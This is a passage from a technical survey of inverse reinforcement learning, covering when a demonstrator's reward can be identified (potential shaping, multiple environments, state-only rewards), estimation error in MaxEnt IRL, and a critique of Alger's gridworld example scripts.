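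A 5×5 grid with four moves has 100 reward entries, one for each move in each cell. The four probabilities in a cell add up to 1, so the policy gives three independent numbers per cell, or 75 in all. It leaves the other 25 undetermined, one value $v(s)$ for each cell. One of these 25 degrees of freedom is a harmless constant added to every reward, but the other 24 change how the rewards of different moves compare. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the reward is also undetermined in any situation the demonstrator has no chance of reaching.

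### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell had met the same freedom in 1999, while looking for ways to speed up ordinary reinforcement learning by adding hints to the reward. They let the reward depend on the next state as well, and showed that one can add

$$\gamma\,\Upsilon(s') - \Upsilon(s)$$

for any function $\Upsilon$ of the state, called a potential, without changing the optimal policies in any environment. Along a trajectory, each $\gamma\Upsilon(s')$ cancels against the $-\Upsilon(s)$ of the following step, and only $-\Upsilon(s_0)$ is left. The agent can't affect that term because it has already started. The fee and refund in the corridor are a case of potential shaping, with a potential of $-1$ in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere.

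Any two rewards from Theorem 1 differ by potential shaping, averaged over the next state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a soft-optimal policy determines a reward of the form $R(s,a,s')$ up to potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. In the corridor, $S'$-redistribution also allows any reward for going right from cell 2 and ending up in cell 2, because this transition never happens.

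### The cone that linear IRL leaves

A policy is optimal when the reward satisfies a set of inequalities, rather than equations like those in Theorem 1. The rewards that satisfy them form a cone, since multiplying any of these rewards by a positive number gives another. On the 5×5 grid with a reward for each move, the rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy have 25 free dimensions out of 100. If the demonstrator's action is strictly the best one in every state, the cone has all 100 dimensions, because a small enough change to any entry of the reward leaves the same action best.

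We can measure the cone's width in the corridor. If we shift and scale the reward so that cell 1 is worth 0 and cell 3 is worth 1, only the reward of cell 2 remains free, and it can lie anywhere between −9 and 1. At −9, the penalty for crossing cell 2 cancels the reward beyond it, so an agent in cell 1 does equally well by staying there. Above 1, the agent would rather remain near cell 2 than stay in cell 3.

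The cone also always contains the zero reward, which is a familiar objection to inverse reinforcement learning. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this objection does not apply to maximum-entropy methods. A soft-optimal agent with a constant reward has only one policy, which in the corridor is to choose between the two actions with equal probability, so any other behaviour rules out a constant reward.

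### Two discount factors or two environments

The coin-flipping demonstrator could be indifferent, or it could be paying the fee and collecting the refund. Observing its behavior under a different discount factor would show which. If $\gamma$ were 0.5, the refund would be worth only 0.5 at the time of paying 0.9, and an agent facing the fee and refund would enter cell 2 from cell 1 about 42% of the time, while an indifferent agent would still enter it half the time.

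Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues generalises this. It applies to two soft-optimal agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Theorem 1 gives a formula for the reward in terms of each agent's policy and its unknown state values, $v_1$ or $v_2$. Setting the two formulas equal for every state and action gives a system of linear equations, which on the 5×5 grid has 100 equations and 50 unknowns. If the solutions differ only by the shifts in $v_1$ and $v_2$ that come from adding a constant to the reward, the two policies identify the reward up to that constant.

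Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can carry out. With $I$ the identity matrix and $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ the transition matrices of action $a$ in the two environments, the reward is identifiable exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1.$$

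The rank of a matrix is the largest number of linearly independent columns it has. This matrix has $2|S|$ columns, one for each unknown value, and a rank of $2|S|-1$ leaves only the constant undetermined.

The condition seems to hold easily when the environments have no special structure. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. The condition also held on a 10×10 grid with 20% noise in one environment and 40% in the other.

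Cao and colleagues show in a numerical example how the second policy helps identify the reward. They drew a random reward for ten states and five actions, computed the exact soft-optimal policy for $\gamma = 0.95$, and fitted a reward to it from six random starting points. All six fits reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but the rewards were wrong. When they also fitted to the policy for $\gamma = 0.25$, all six fits recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

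Additional environments also help when the demonstrator is strictly optimal, although the scale of the reward then stays unknown. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), the observer designs the environments. The observer first finds the best and worst states by letting the agent choose between pairs of states. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there forever and a gamble that sends it to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. The $\alpha$ at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. One environment can contain a separate choice for every state, so the number of environments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the required precision.

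Few observers have this much control, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a maze. In their example, an agent takes the shortest path to a cell $x$. It might also like a cell $y$ on one of several equally short paths, but you can't tell from the original maze. In a redesigned maze, it goes to $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most four, which shows how the two rewards compare. The errors were large with a single maze. They tried the linear programme on 100 random 10×10 mazes with ten penalty settings, and even the best combination misjudged some cell's reward by more than 5 on average, when the largest reward was 10.

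### A constant reward and a known end

A deadline can take the place of a second environment. With one move left, an agent's choice depends only on the immediate rewards. With two moves left, its choice also depends on what the next move can earn. If the reward stays the same throughout, comparing the agent's choices in these two situations separates immediate from future reward.

In the corridor, three moves are enough. Suppose the demonstrator starts in cell 1 and each of the six cell-action pairs has its own reward. Without wind, the difference between two trajectories' log probabilities equals the difference between their total rewards. In the table, L and R stand for left and right, and $r(1,\text{L})$ is the reward for going left in cell 1.

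| Compare | With | Difference in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| LLR | LLL | $r(1,\text{R}) - r(1,\text{L})$ |
| LRL | LLR | $r(2,\text{L}) - r(1,\text{L})$ |
| LRR | LLR | $r(2,\text{R}) - r(1,\text{L})$ |
| RRL | LRR | $r(3,\text{L}) - r(1,\text{L})$ |
| RRR | LRR | $r(3,\text{R}) - r(1,\text{L})$ |

These five differences identify all six rewards up to a constant. Two moves would not be enough, because the agent would never act in cell 3.

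Kim and colleagues give a general condition for identifying the reward when moves are deterministic and the horizon is known. They draw a graph whose points are state-action pairs, and assume that every point can be reached from every other. If the horizon is long enough, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. A single state in which the agent can stay put is enough, because it creates a loop of length 1. They therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values to build a maze in which the mouse can stand still.

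Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions, provided the actions differ enough in where they lead. The result depends on the reward being constant over time. If the reward can change at every step, each state again has one free number at every step.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

In most of the gridworlds in this literature, the reward depends on the agent's current cell and not on the action it takes there. This assumption can remove the ambiguity without a second environment or a finite horizon. As in the linear programme, the current cell's reward cancels when we compare actions. With $\lambda = 1$, the log-odds of two actions equal $\gamma$ times the difference in value between the cells they lead to.

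Suppose the corridor demonstrator is soft-optimal with reward (0, 0, 1) and $\gamma = 0.9$, and has no deadline. An observer with unlimited data would find the following.

| Cell | Probability of going right | Log-odds | Equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.1% | 0.713 | $0.9(V_2 - V_1)$ |
| 2 | 85.1% | 1.742 | $0.9(V_3 - V_1)$ |
| 3 | 73.7% | 1.030 | $0.9(V_3 - V_2)$ |

The first two rows give $V_2 - V_1 = 0.792$ and $V_3 - V_1 = 1.936$. Setting $V_1 = 0$ and substituting these values into the formula of Theorem 1 gives a reward of (−1.11, −1.11, −0.11), which is the true reward minus 1.11 in every cell. Linear IRL allowed any reward between −9 and 1 for cell 2, but the action frequencies narrow this to a single value.

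A reward that depends on the cell alone can explain the behaviour only if the third row's log-odds equal the second row's minus the first's. They do, apart from rounding.

Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one move from some common state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. When moves are deterministic, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. In the corridor, an agent in cell 1 can reach cells 1 and 2, and an agent in cell 2 can reach cells 1 and 3, so all three are linked. All states in the ordinary 5×5 grid are linked too, and the reward is still identifiable with wind, because the wind adds the same random moves to every action and so cancels when we compare actions.

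A small change to the grid makes the reward unidentifiable. The changed grid has an even number of cells per side, such as 6×6, and its edges wrap around instead of being walls. An agent that leaves on the right comes back in on the left, and one that leaves at the top comes back in at the bottom. The agent has four moves and cannot wait. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes the colour of the agent's cell, so the agent alternates between black and white whatever it does.

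Suppose each black cell gives a reward of 1 and each white cell gives 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that starts on black collects a discounted total of $1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \ldots \approx 5.26$, and one that starts on white collects about 4.74, whatever moves they make. Adding a reward that depends only on colour to the true reward therefore leaves behaviour unchanged, and no amount of data will reveal the addition.

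Changing the discount factor does not help identify the reward on this grid. Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors in the same environment identify a general reward under exactly the condition that identifies a state-only reward from one agent. A known deadline does not help either, because every loop on this grid has an even length. An action that lets the agent wait would solve the problem, and so would an ordinary wall, because an agent that walks into a wall stays in place.

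The problem in the artificial chessboard example also arises whenever part of the state changes regardless of what the person does. Weather is one example. A person may be much happier on sunny days, but their actions will not show it if sunshine adds the same amount to their reward whatever they do. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes such a variable, no number of demonstrators can identify a general reward, even if the variable behaves differently in each demonstrator's environment. They note that such variables are common in economics and finance, for example in models of customer demand and stock prices.

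### What features and penalties do

Suppose the demonstrator on the wrap-around grid receives a reward of 1 in a goal cell and an extra 0.5 in every black cell. An agent with the colour reward behaves identically to one without it, so a researcher whose only feature is the goal cell will get a single estimate that fits the behaviour perfectly but leaves out the colour reward. The researcher cannot detect the omission from the fit.

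With one feature per cell, the model can at least represent a reward that depends on colour, but a penalty on large weights shrinks any component that does not improve the fit. Without a penalty, the result depends on the starting weights. In finite recordings of equal length from the same starting cell, the demonstrator and the model make the same total number of visits to black cells, so the gradient entries for those cells add up to zero. If plain gradient ascent starts with all weights at zero, the average weight of the black cells therefore stays at zero.

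*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly selects one reward from the compatible set by least squares and derives guarantees for estimating it. With enough data, such a method converges on the selected reward, which need not be the demonstrator's.

Features do add information when there are independent grounds for choosing them. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently of its decisions. With 400 states, identifying the reward from two environments requires a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and the cost of investment. Under this assumption the reward was exactly identifiable, with no unknown constant, because no combination of the three features is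 constant. The result is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that these three features make up the firm's reward.

### When the ambiguity matters

This ambiguity does not matter for copying the demonstrator in the same environment. Skalse and Abate prove that all rewards compatible with a soft-optimal policy rank every possible policy in the same order, as long as the transitions and discount factor stay the same. Any of these rewards therefore has an expected value difference of zero.

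Data from a strictly optimal demonstrator give a weaker guarantee, because the compatible rewards may share a best policy but rank other policies differently. For example, the corridor rewards (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0, 1) rank the following two policies in opposite order. An agent that starts in cell 1 and moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 collects about 2.4 under the first reward and 2.6 under the second, while one that stays in cell 1 collects 0 under the first and 5 under the second.

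Differences between rewards that are harmless in the original environment can cause serious mistakes in a changed one. If the door between cells 2 and 3 is closed in the coin-flipping example, going right in cell 2 leaves the agent where it is. A demonstrator whose true reward is constant will still flip coins. But if the program had returned the reward with the fee and the refund attached to actions, going right in cell 2 would still give the refund of 1, and a soft-optimal agent would push against the closed door 82% of the time. Making the refund depend on actually leaving the cell would remove the mistake, but the recordings contain no failed moves, so they can't show which version is right.

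Skalse and Abate show that if the transition probabilities change at all, two rewards that fit the original data equally well can be as far apart in the new environment as the paper's distance measure allows. The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided that actions have some effect on the next state. For example, suppose an action succeeds 70% of the time, and the reward is 300 for success and −700 for failure. The average is zero, so this reward fits the same behaviour as one that is always zero. If the success rate falls to 69%, the average becomes −10.

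This worst-case result covers rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the outcome together. Few people would believe in a reward of 300 and −700 that happened to cancel at exactly the recorded success rate. A researcher with good reason to think the reward depends only on the state can rule out such a reward. If all the states are also linked, the estimate will carry over to any environment with the same states.

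A reward can work in a new environment without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward learned in two environments works in a third exactly when watching a demonstrator in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this on a 10×10 grid where wind pushes the agent one extra step and the wind's current direction is part of the state. The agent's actions don't affect the wind, so the reward can never be fully identified. After four demonstrators with different wind patterns, however, more demonstrators did not narrow down the reward further, and a reward that fitted all four produced an optimal policy for a new pattern.

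### Assuming that rewards are simple

Without a second environment, one can assume that the true reward has a simple structure and look for the simplest reward that fits. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) do this in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* for rewards that change over time, where the ambiguity is greatest. On a 5×5 grid with 50 steps, even when the policy is known exactly, the reward has 1,250 free parameters, one for each cell and step.

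Shehab and colleagues' sparsity prior assumes that the reward rarely changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches. In their tests, the true reward switched five times. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five at the right times. It needed 8 million trajectories to do the same from recorded trajectories, and with 200,000 it found about one switch on average.

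Their rank prior assumes that the reward at every step is a mixture of a few fixed features, which the algorithm has to find. With the rewards arranged as a matrix with one column per step, this becomes a search for a low-rank matrix. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values instead, a standard substitute that makes the problem convex. The test reward combined two features, a home cell and a water cell, whose weights drifted over time.

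They then transferred the estimated rewards to two changed grids, one with barriers and one with "sticky" cells that the agent has trouble leaving. The table gives the log-likelihood of the true agent's behaviour on these grids, so numbers closer to zero are better. Dynamic IRL is an earlier method for rewards that change over time.

| Source of the predictions | Barriers | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
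| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Rank prior | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Dynamic IRL | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| MaxEnt IRL | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| True agent's policy from the old grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The rank prior comes close to the true reward in both grids. The MaxEnt IRL reward predicts worse than reusing the old policy, even though Shehab and colleagues gave the method the true features. This is a poor result, since the method's reward is supposed to carry over better than copied behaviour. Ambiguity is not necessarily the cause, because this version fitted a single fixed reward to a demonstrator whose reward kept changing. The rank prior also had the advantage of being correct, since the test reward did consist of two features.

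## Estimation error from a finite set of trajectories

The identification results apply to an observer who knows the demonstrator's action probabilities exactly, but a real observer has to estimate them from a limited number of trajectories. In MaxEnt IRL, the likelihood depends on the data only through the average feature counts $\tilde f$, so sampling error affects the estimated weights only through $\tilde f$.

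### From trajectories to feature counts

Ziebart and colleagues mention, without writing it out, a standard argument that bounds the error in the counts. Suppose the total of a feature along a trajectory always lies between 0 and $B$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over $m$ independent trajectories is off by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2/B^2}$. With $K$ features, the chance that at least one of them is off by that much is at most $K$ times as large, which is the union bound. Setting the result equal to $\delta$ and solving for the error gives

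$$\varepsilon = B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For the 5×5 grid with one visit count per cell, 15-step trajectories and 95% confidence, $B = 15$, $K = 25$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The bound then guarantees every count to within about 6.2 visits with 20 trajectories, and to within about 0.62 with 2,000.

The margin depends much less on the number of features than on the number of trajectories, because the number of features appears only inside the logarithm. With 2,500 features instead of 25, the margin for 20 trajectories would rise from 6.2 to 8.0. Ziebart and colleagues present this as an advantage over margin-based methods and models of single actions, which scale linearly in the number of features.

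The bound is very pessimistic. The 25 counts add up to 15, so the average cell gets 0.6 visits, and a margin of 6.2 is too wide to be much use. Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, in which the demonstrator spends all 15 steps in a cell on half its runs and none on the others. If the demonstrator visits the cell once on half its runs and never on the others, the standard error of the estimated count with 20 trajectories is 0.11. A normal approximation that allows for 25 simultaneous estimates then gives a margin of about 0.35.

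### From feature counts to weights

How much an error in the counts matters depends on how sharply the likelihood peaks. Its curvature is the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the feature totals under the model, and a small error $\Delta f$ in the counts changes the weights by about $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta f$. In the two-move corridor, with the weight of cell 1 fixed at 0, the matrices for cells 2 and 3 are

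$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}0.09 & 0.06\\ 0.06 & 0.24\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix}13.3 & -3.3\\ -3.3 & 5.0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The original 20 trajectories contained 12 right-right, 3 right-left, 3 left-right and 2 left-left, which gave weights of (0, 0.41, 1.39). Suppose a second sample from the same demonstrator contains 14, 2, 2 and 2 of these. The average number of visits to cell 3 rises from 0.6 to 0.7, and the average for cell 2 stays at 0.9. The changes predicted from the matrix are −0.33 for cell 2's weight and +0.50 for cell 3's. The exact fit is (0, 0, 1.95), so the actual changes are −0.41 and +0.56.

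The estimated reward is no longer higher in cell 2 than in cell 1 because two trajectories came out differently. An agent that maximises either reward still goes right everywhere, so the expected value difference would be the same for both.

Dividing $\Sigma^{-1}$ by the number of trajectories gives the approximate variances of the weights. The standard errors are 0.82 for cell 2 and 0.50 for cell 3, so the 95% intervals run from about −1.2 to 2.0 and from 0.4 to 2.4. The data support a preference for cell 3 over cell 1 but do not settle the sign of the weight for cell 2. It would take about 310 trajectories in the same proportions for the cell 2 interval to exclude zero. The variance of the cell 2 weight is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac16$, and the $\tfrac12$ comes from the two left-left trajectories, so the rarest behaviour in the sample contributes most of the uncertainty.

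### Weights that diverge

A third sample might contain 14 right-right, 3 right-left, 3 left-right and no left-left trajectories, so the demonstrator visits cell 2 exactly once in every trajectory. Any finite weights give left-left some probability, so raising the weight of cell 2 always improves the fit. The weight of cell 2 therefore goes to infinity, while the weight of cell 3 approaches $\ln(14/3) \approx 1.54$. If the true probability of left-left is 10%, about one in eight samples of 20 trajectories will contain none.

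Finite weights exist only if the average counts lie strictly inside the convex hull of the counts that single paths can produce. For cells 2 and 3 of the corridor, the hull is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The original sample's average counts are inside it, at (0.9, 0.6). The third sample's are on an edge, at (1, 0.7), and those of a demonstrator that always goes right are at the corner (1, 1).

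In a world without wind, an optimal demonstrator's counts are always on the boundary. They maximise the true reward, which is linear in the counts, and a linear function that isn't constant reaches its maximum only on the boundary. So MaxEnt IRL has no finite answer for the consistent behaviour that suits linear IRL.

Cao and colleagues note that a soft-optimal agent becomes strictly optimal only as the weight on entropy goes to zero. MaxEnt IRL in effect estimates the reward divided by that weight. For a demonstrator that never errs, the weight is zero, so the estimate of any real preference is infinite.

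A demonstrator that rarely errs has finite weights, but its small preferences are hard to estimate. With true weights of (0, 2.41, 4.53), the corridor demonstrator goes right-right on 98% of its runs. At these weights, the smallest curvature of the likelihood is about 1/75 of its value at the original weights, so estimating the least certain combination of weights to the same precision takes about 75 times as many trajectories.

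### Making the answer finite, and the bias this adds

An L2 penalty subtracts a multiple of the sum of the squared weights from the average log-likelihood. The weights in the table were estimated with a multiple of 0.05 and a penalty on all three weights, then shifted so that cell 1 has weight 0. The counts are in the order right-right, right-left, left-right, left-left.

| Sample | Weights without a penalty | Weights with the L2 penalty |
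|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 3, 2 | (0, 0.41, 1.39) | (0, 0.57, 1.12) |
| 14, 2, 2, 2 | (0, 0, 1.95) | (0, 0.52, 1.45) |
| 14, 3, 3, 0 | (0, ∞, 1.54) | (0, 1.33, 1.43) |
| 20, 0, 0, 0 | (0, ∞, ∞) | (0, 1.54, 2.71) |

The penalised weights are finite and vary less between samples, but they are biased. The penalty pulls all three weights towards each other, which lowers cell 3's weight and raises cell 2's in the first row. In the second row, the preference for cell 2 over cell 1 comes entirely from the penalty.

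The penalty also keeps the expected counts from matching the recorded counts. At the penalised maximum, the recorded count minus the expected count equals 0.1 times the weight, so in the first row the expected number of visits to cell 3 is 0.54, while the demonstrator made 0.6. If the penalty stays the same as the sample grows, the bias stays the same too, so a researcher who wants the bias to vanish has to reduce the penalty as data come in.

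An L1 penalty uses the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, and can give a different reward estimate from the same data. With 20 right-right trajectories and a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, the estimated reward is (0, 2.94, 2.94). An agent with this reward is indifferent in cell 3 between staying and stepping back to cell 2, while an agent with the L2 estimate would stay.

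The L1 penalty corresponds to a margin of error in the feature matching, so it can be set to the margin that Hoeffding's inequality guarantees. For the original corridor sample, that margin is 0.35 visits for cells 2 and 3 and 0.69 for cell 1, and the fitted reward is (0, 0, 0.02). A penalty with this guarantee removes nearly all the information in the data, so in practice people have to choose a smaller one, by cross-validation or by judgement.

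Stopping the optimiser early also keeps the weights finite. If the demonstrator always goes right-right, one gradient step of size 1 from zero gives weights of (0, 1.25, 1.75). Later steps change the weights less and less. In the long run, taking ten times as many steps adds about 2.3 to the weight of cell 3 and half that to the weight of cell 2. The size of the reward then depends on the step size and the stopping rule, which papers don't always report.

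### States the demonstrator rarely visits

With one feature per cell, MaxEnt IRL gives a negative weight to any reachable cell that the demonstrator never visited. The recorded count for such a cell is zero, but the model's expected count is positive at any finite weights, so without a penalty the weight decreases without bound. With the L2 penalty from the table, the weight stops at −10 times the expected number of visits. A cell visited an average of once per 100 runs under the model therefore gets a weight of −0.1, whether the demonstrator dislikes it or just had no reason to pass through.

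The data contain no information about the reward of a cell that no path can reach in the time available. If we add a cell 4 to the right of cell 3 in the two-move corridor, its count is zero on every path, so its gradient is zero and the penalty keeps its weight at zero. Before the shift, the penalised weights of the other cells are (−0.56, 0.01, 0.56), so the estimate ranks cell 4 below cell 3 and almost level with cell 2, whatever reward the demonstrator assigns to it.

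If cells 3 and 4 share a feature, cell 4 gets its reward from the visits to cell 3. The reward can therefore extend to cells that don't appear in the data, as long as the demonstrator values the two cells alike. Ziebart and colleagues relied on shared features in the taxi study, where they fitted 22 feature weights to roughly 1,850 training trips. That would have been far too few trips to estimate a separate weight for each of over 300,000 road segments.

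One can estimate how many trajectories it takes to see every state at least once. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) bounds the chance of missing a state that the demonstrator can reach by

$$|S|\,(1-p_{\min})^N,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of such states, $N$ is the number of trajectories and $p_{\min}$ is the probability that a trajectory visits the rarest of them. For 25 cells and a rarest cell that appears in 5% of runs, 122 trajectories are enough for 95% confidence. If it appears in 1% of runs, it takes 619.

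Observing the demonstrator in a state once gives little information about how likely it is to take each action there. The rewards in Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues contain the logarithm of each action's probability, which is hard to estimate precisely when the probability is small. If an observer sees the demonstrator in a state 500 times, the standard error of the estimated log probability is about 0.04 for an action it takes half the time, but 0.44 for one it takes 1% of the time.

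Gleave and Toyer note that asking people to compare outcomes directly can avoid the ambiguity about unvisited states but requires more mental effort.

### How fast the error falls

For rewards that are linear in the features, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories, so halving the error in the weights takes four times as many trajectories. Like the corridor calculation, the proof uses the curvature to convert error in the counts into error in the weights. It also shows that, for large enough samples, the linear approximation is accurate to within a constant factor of about 1.6.

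The theorem requires bounded features and weights, some curvature in every direction, and a minimum number of trajectories that increases as the curvature decreases. The weights cannot diverge because the theorem assumes they are bounded. A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can achieve a faster rate when transitions are deterministic and the model is correct.

Random transitions make the estimate less precise, because the feature counts then depend partly on luck. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions avoids this, as it did with the coin toss, but makes the problem non-convex. Nobody yet knows whether an algorithm can be both statistically optimal and computationally practical here. In a 2008 footnote, Ziebart and colleagues sketched a remedy that fits the model to the recorded counts, runs the fitted policy in the environment to get better counts, and repeats.

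*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, by Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, drops the assumption of linear features. It first estimates the demonstrator's policy by penalised maximum likelihood and then applies its least-squares rule to select a reward. Its main bound on the squared error is, up to constants,

$$\lambda^2\left(\log\frac1\alpha + 2\right)\left[\Delta + \frac{C_N\,\tau_{\text{mix}}}{N}\right].$$

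- $N$ is the number of recorded steps in one long trajectory, and $\lambda$ is the weight on entropy.
- $\tau_{\text{mix}}$ is the mixing time, roughly how many steps it takes for the agent's position to stop depending on where it was. Slow mixing means that successive steps repeat much of the same information.
- $\alpha$ is a floor on the probability of every action. The bound goes to infinity as the floor goes to zero, which is the never-erring demonstrator again.
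- $C_N$ measures the complexity of the set of candidate policies and grows only logarithmically with $N$.
- $\Delta$ is the smallest achievable sum of misfit and penalty, and more data do not reduce it.

With a fixed set of candidate policies, the second term in the brackets falls almost as fast as $1/N$. If the observer knows only that the demonstrator's soft action values vary smoothly over a $d$-dimensional state space, the squared error falls as $N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $\beta$ measures the smoothness. A lower bound shows that this rate is essentially the best possible. For $\beta = 2$, halving the unsquared error takes 8 times as much data in two dimensions and 64 times as much in eight.

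These bounds assume the transition probabilities are known. When they are unknown, the paper gives an algorithm that needs a second, independent recording. The algorithm's error bound contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, which is 10,000 for a discount factor of 0.9, so the bound shows that the method converges but is little help in deciding how much data to collect.

The error in all these results is an average weighted by how often the demonstrator visits each state. If a state accounts for one step in 10,000, an error of 100 in its reward adds only 1 to the mean squared error.

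### Confidence intervals

The corridor intervals rely on the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, construct intervals without this assumption. To identify a single reward, they require a known average reward in every state, for example by setting the reward of one reference action to zero. The difference in value between two policies can be identified without this requirement as long as the transitions and discount factor stay the same, because every compatible reward gives the same difference.

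Regularisation biases flexible estimates of a policy, such as those from a neural network, and ordinary standard errors ignore this bias. The method estimates how the bias affects the final estimate and subtracts that effect, using separate parts of the data for fitting and correction. The remaining bias is mostly a product of two estimation errors, which is negligible if both are fairly small, so the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate becomes valid in large samples.

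In simulations with two continuous state variables and four actions, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated value of a fixed policy. The uncorrected estimate's bias grew from 0.046 with 2,500 trajectories to 0.082 with 10,000, while the corrected estimate's bias fell from 0.036 to 0.014. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 90% to 94% of runs at the two smaller sample sizes and in 94% to 97% at the largest.

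van der Laan and colleagues also applied the method to 731 episodes of acute illness among American workers in 1987. Each day a person chose whether to work and whether to see a doctor. The sample is much smaller than any in the simulations, so the intervals may well be too narrow.

If nobody could see a doctor in the first three days, the value of the patients' behaviour would rise by an estimated 0.38, with an interval of 0.29 to 0.47. This value leaves out the entropy bonus, which in Rust's interpretation stands for reasons that the patients knew but the data did not include, so the rise does not show that patients would be better off with fewer options. With the bonus included, removing options could never increase the value in the model.

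The rewards depend heavily on the discount factor, which the method takes as known. The values below are the estimated rewards on the first day of illness for staying at home relative to working, without seeing a doctor in either case.

| Assumed daily discount factor | Estimated reward | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.18 | −0.08 to 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.35 to 1.37 |

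With a discount factor of 0.90, the reward can't be distinguished from zero, but with 0.99 it is clearly positive. Each interval covers only the sampling error for one assumed discount factor, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which factor is right.

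## Gridworld tests of the two methods side by side

A fair gridworld test of linear IRL against MaxEnt IRL would give both methods the same recorded trajectories and discount factor, and score them the same way. Few published tests meet all three conditions, and one of the most reused sets of example code meets none of them.

### Alger's example scripts

Alger (2017) wrote Python versions of both methods in 2015 and 2016 for a university course. Lu (2017) says in *irl-imitation* that Alger's program strongly influenced another MaxEnt implementation, which GitHub users have copied 150 times.

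Alger's example scripts for the two methods both use the 5×5 grid with 30% wind and a reward of 1 in the upper-right cell, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | Linear IRL script | MaxEnt IRL script |
|---|---|---|
| Data | the action in all 25 cells | 20 trajectories of 15 steps |
| Demonstrator | a fixed optimal policy | right or up at random |
| Discount factor | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Fitting | penalty of 5, rewards between −1 and 1 | 200 gradient steps of size 0.01 from random weights |

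The two demonstrators also behave differently. The one in the MaxEnt script chooses right or up with equal probability in every cell, including the cells along the top and right-hand walls, where half of its choices leave it in place. The code has a rule for the walls, but it checks for the wrong position, so it never applies. This demonstrator spends about two of its 15 recorded steps in the goal cell.

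Each script ends by drawing the true reward and the estimate as two colour maps. Neither script computes a score, so a user has to judge the match by eye.

The linear map should be blank, because with a penalty of 5 the exact solution of the linear programme is zero in every cell. The demonstrator never goes left, so the margins of its actions over the next-best action can't be larger than their margins over going left. For any reward whose absolute values add up to 1, the margins over going left add up to less than 4.3. The penalty on the same reward is 5, so a reward of zero scores better. By Ng and Russell's formula, the true reward has a total margin of only about 1.7. The all-zero solution appears whenever the penalty exceeds its critical value.

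The plot may not look blank, though, because the script lets the plotting software choose the colour scale. The software will stretch whatever tiny numbers the solver leaves across the full range from darkest to brightest, so it helps to read the colour bar before the picture.

A smaller penalty would not recover the true reward either, because the code departs from Ng and Russell's formula. They relabel the actions so that the demonstrator takes $a_1$ everywhere. Alger's code skips this step and values each cell as if the agent would repeat that cell's action for ever. In the cell diagonally below the goal, the policy's action is up. An agent that keeps going up gets stuck against the top wall until the wind blows it sideways into the goal, while one that goes right and then keeps going up walks straight in. Under the true reward, the policy's action therefore looks worse than going right,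 so the linear programme excludes the true reward as inconsistent with the policy.

The MaxEnt map has a different problem. It slopes up toward the goal, whereas the true reward is a single peak. With a discount factor of 0.01, a reward two moves away counts for a hundredth of a reward one move away. Given the true reward, the model's agent moves almost at random until it is next to the goal, and even there it chooses the move into the goal only about 40% of the time. The demonstrator heads for the corner from the start, and the model can match that only if the fitted weights rise from cell to cell along the way.

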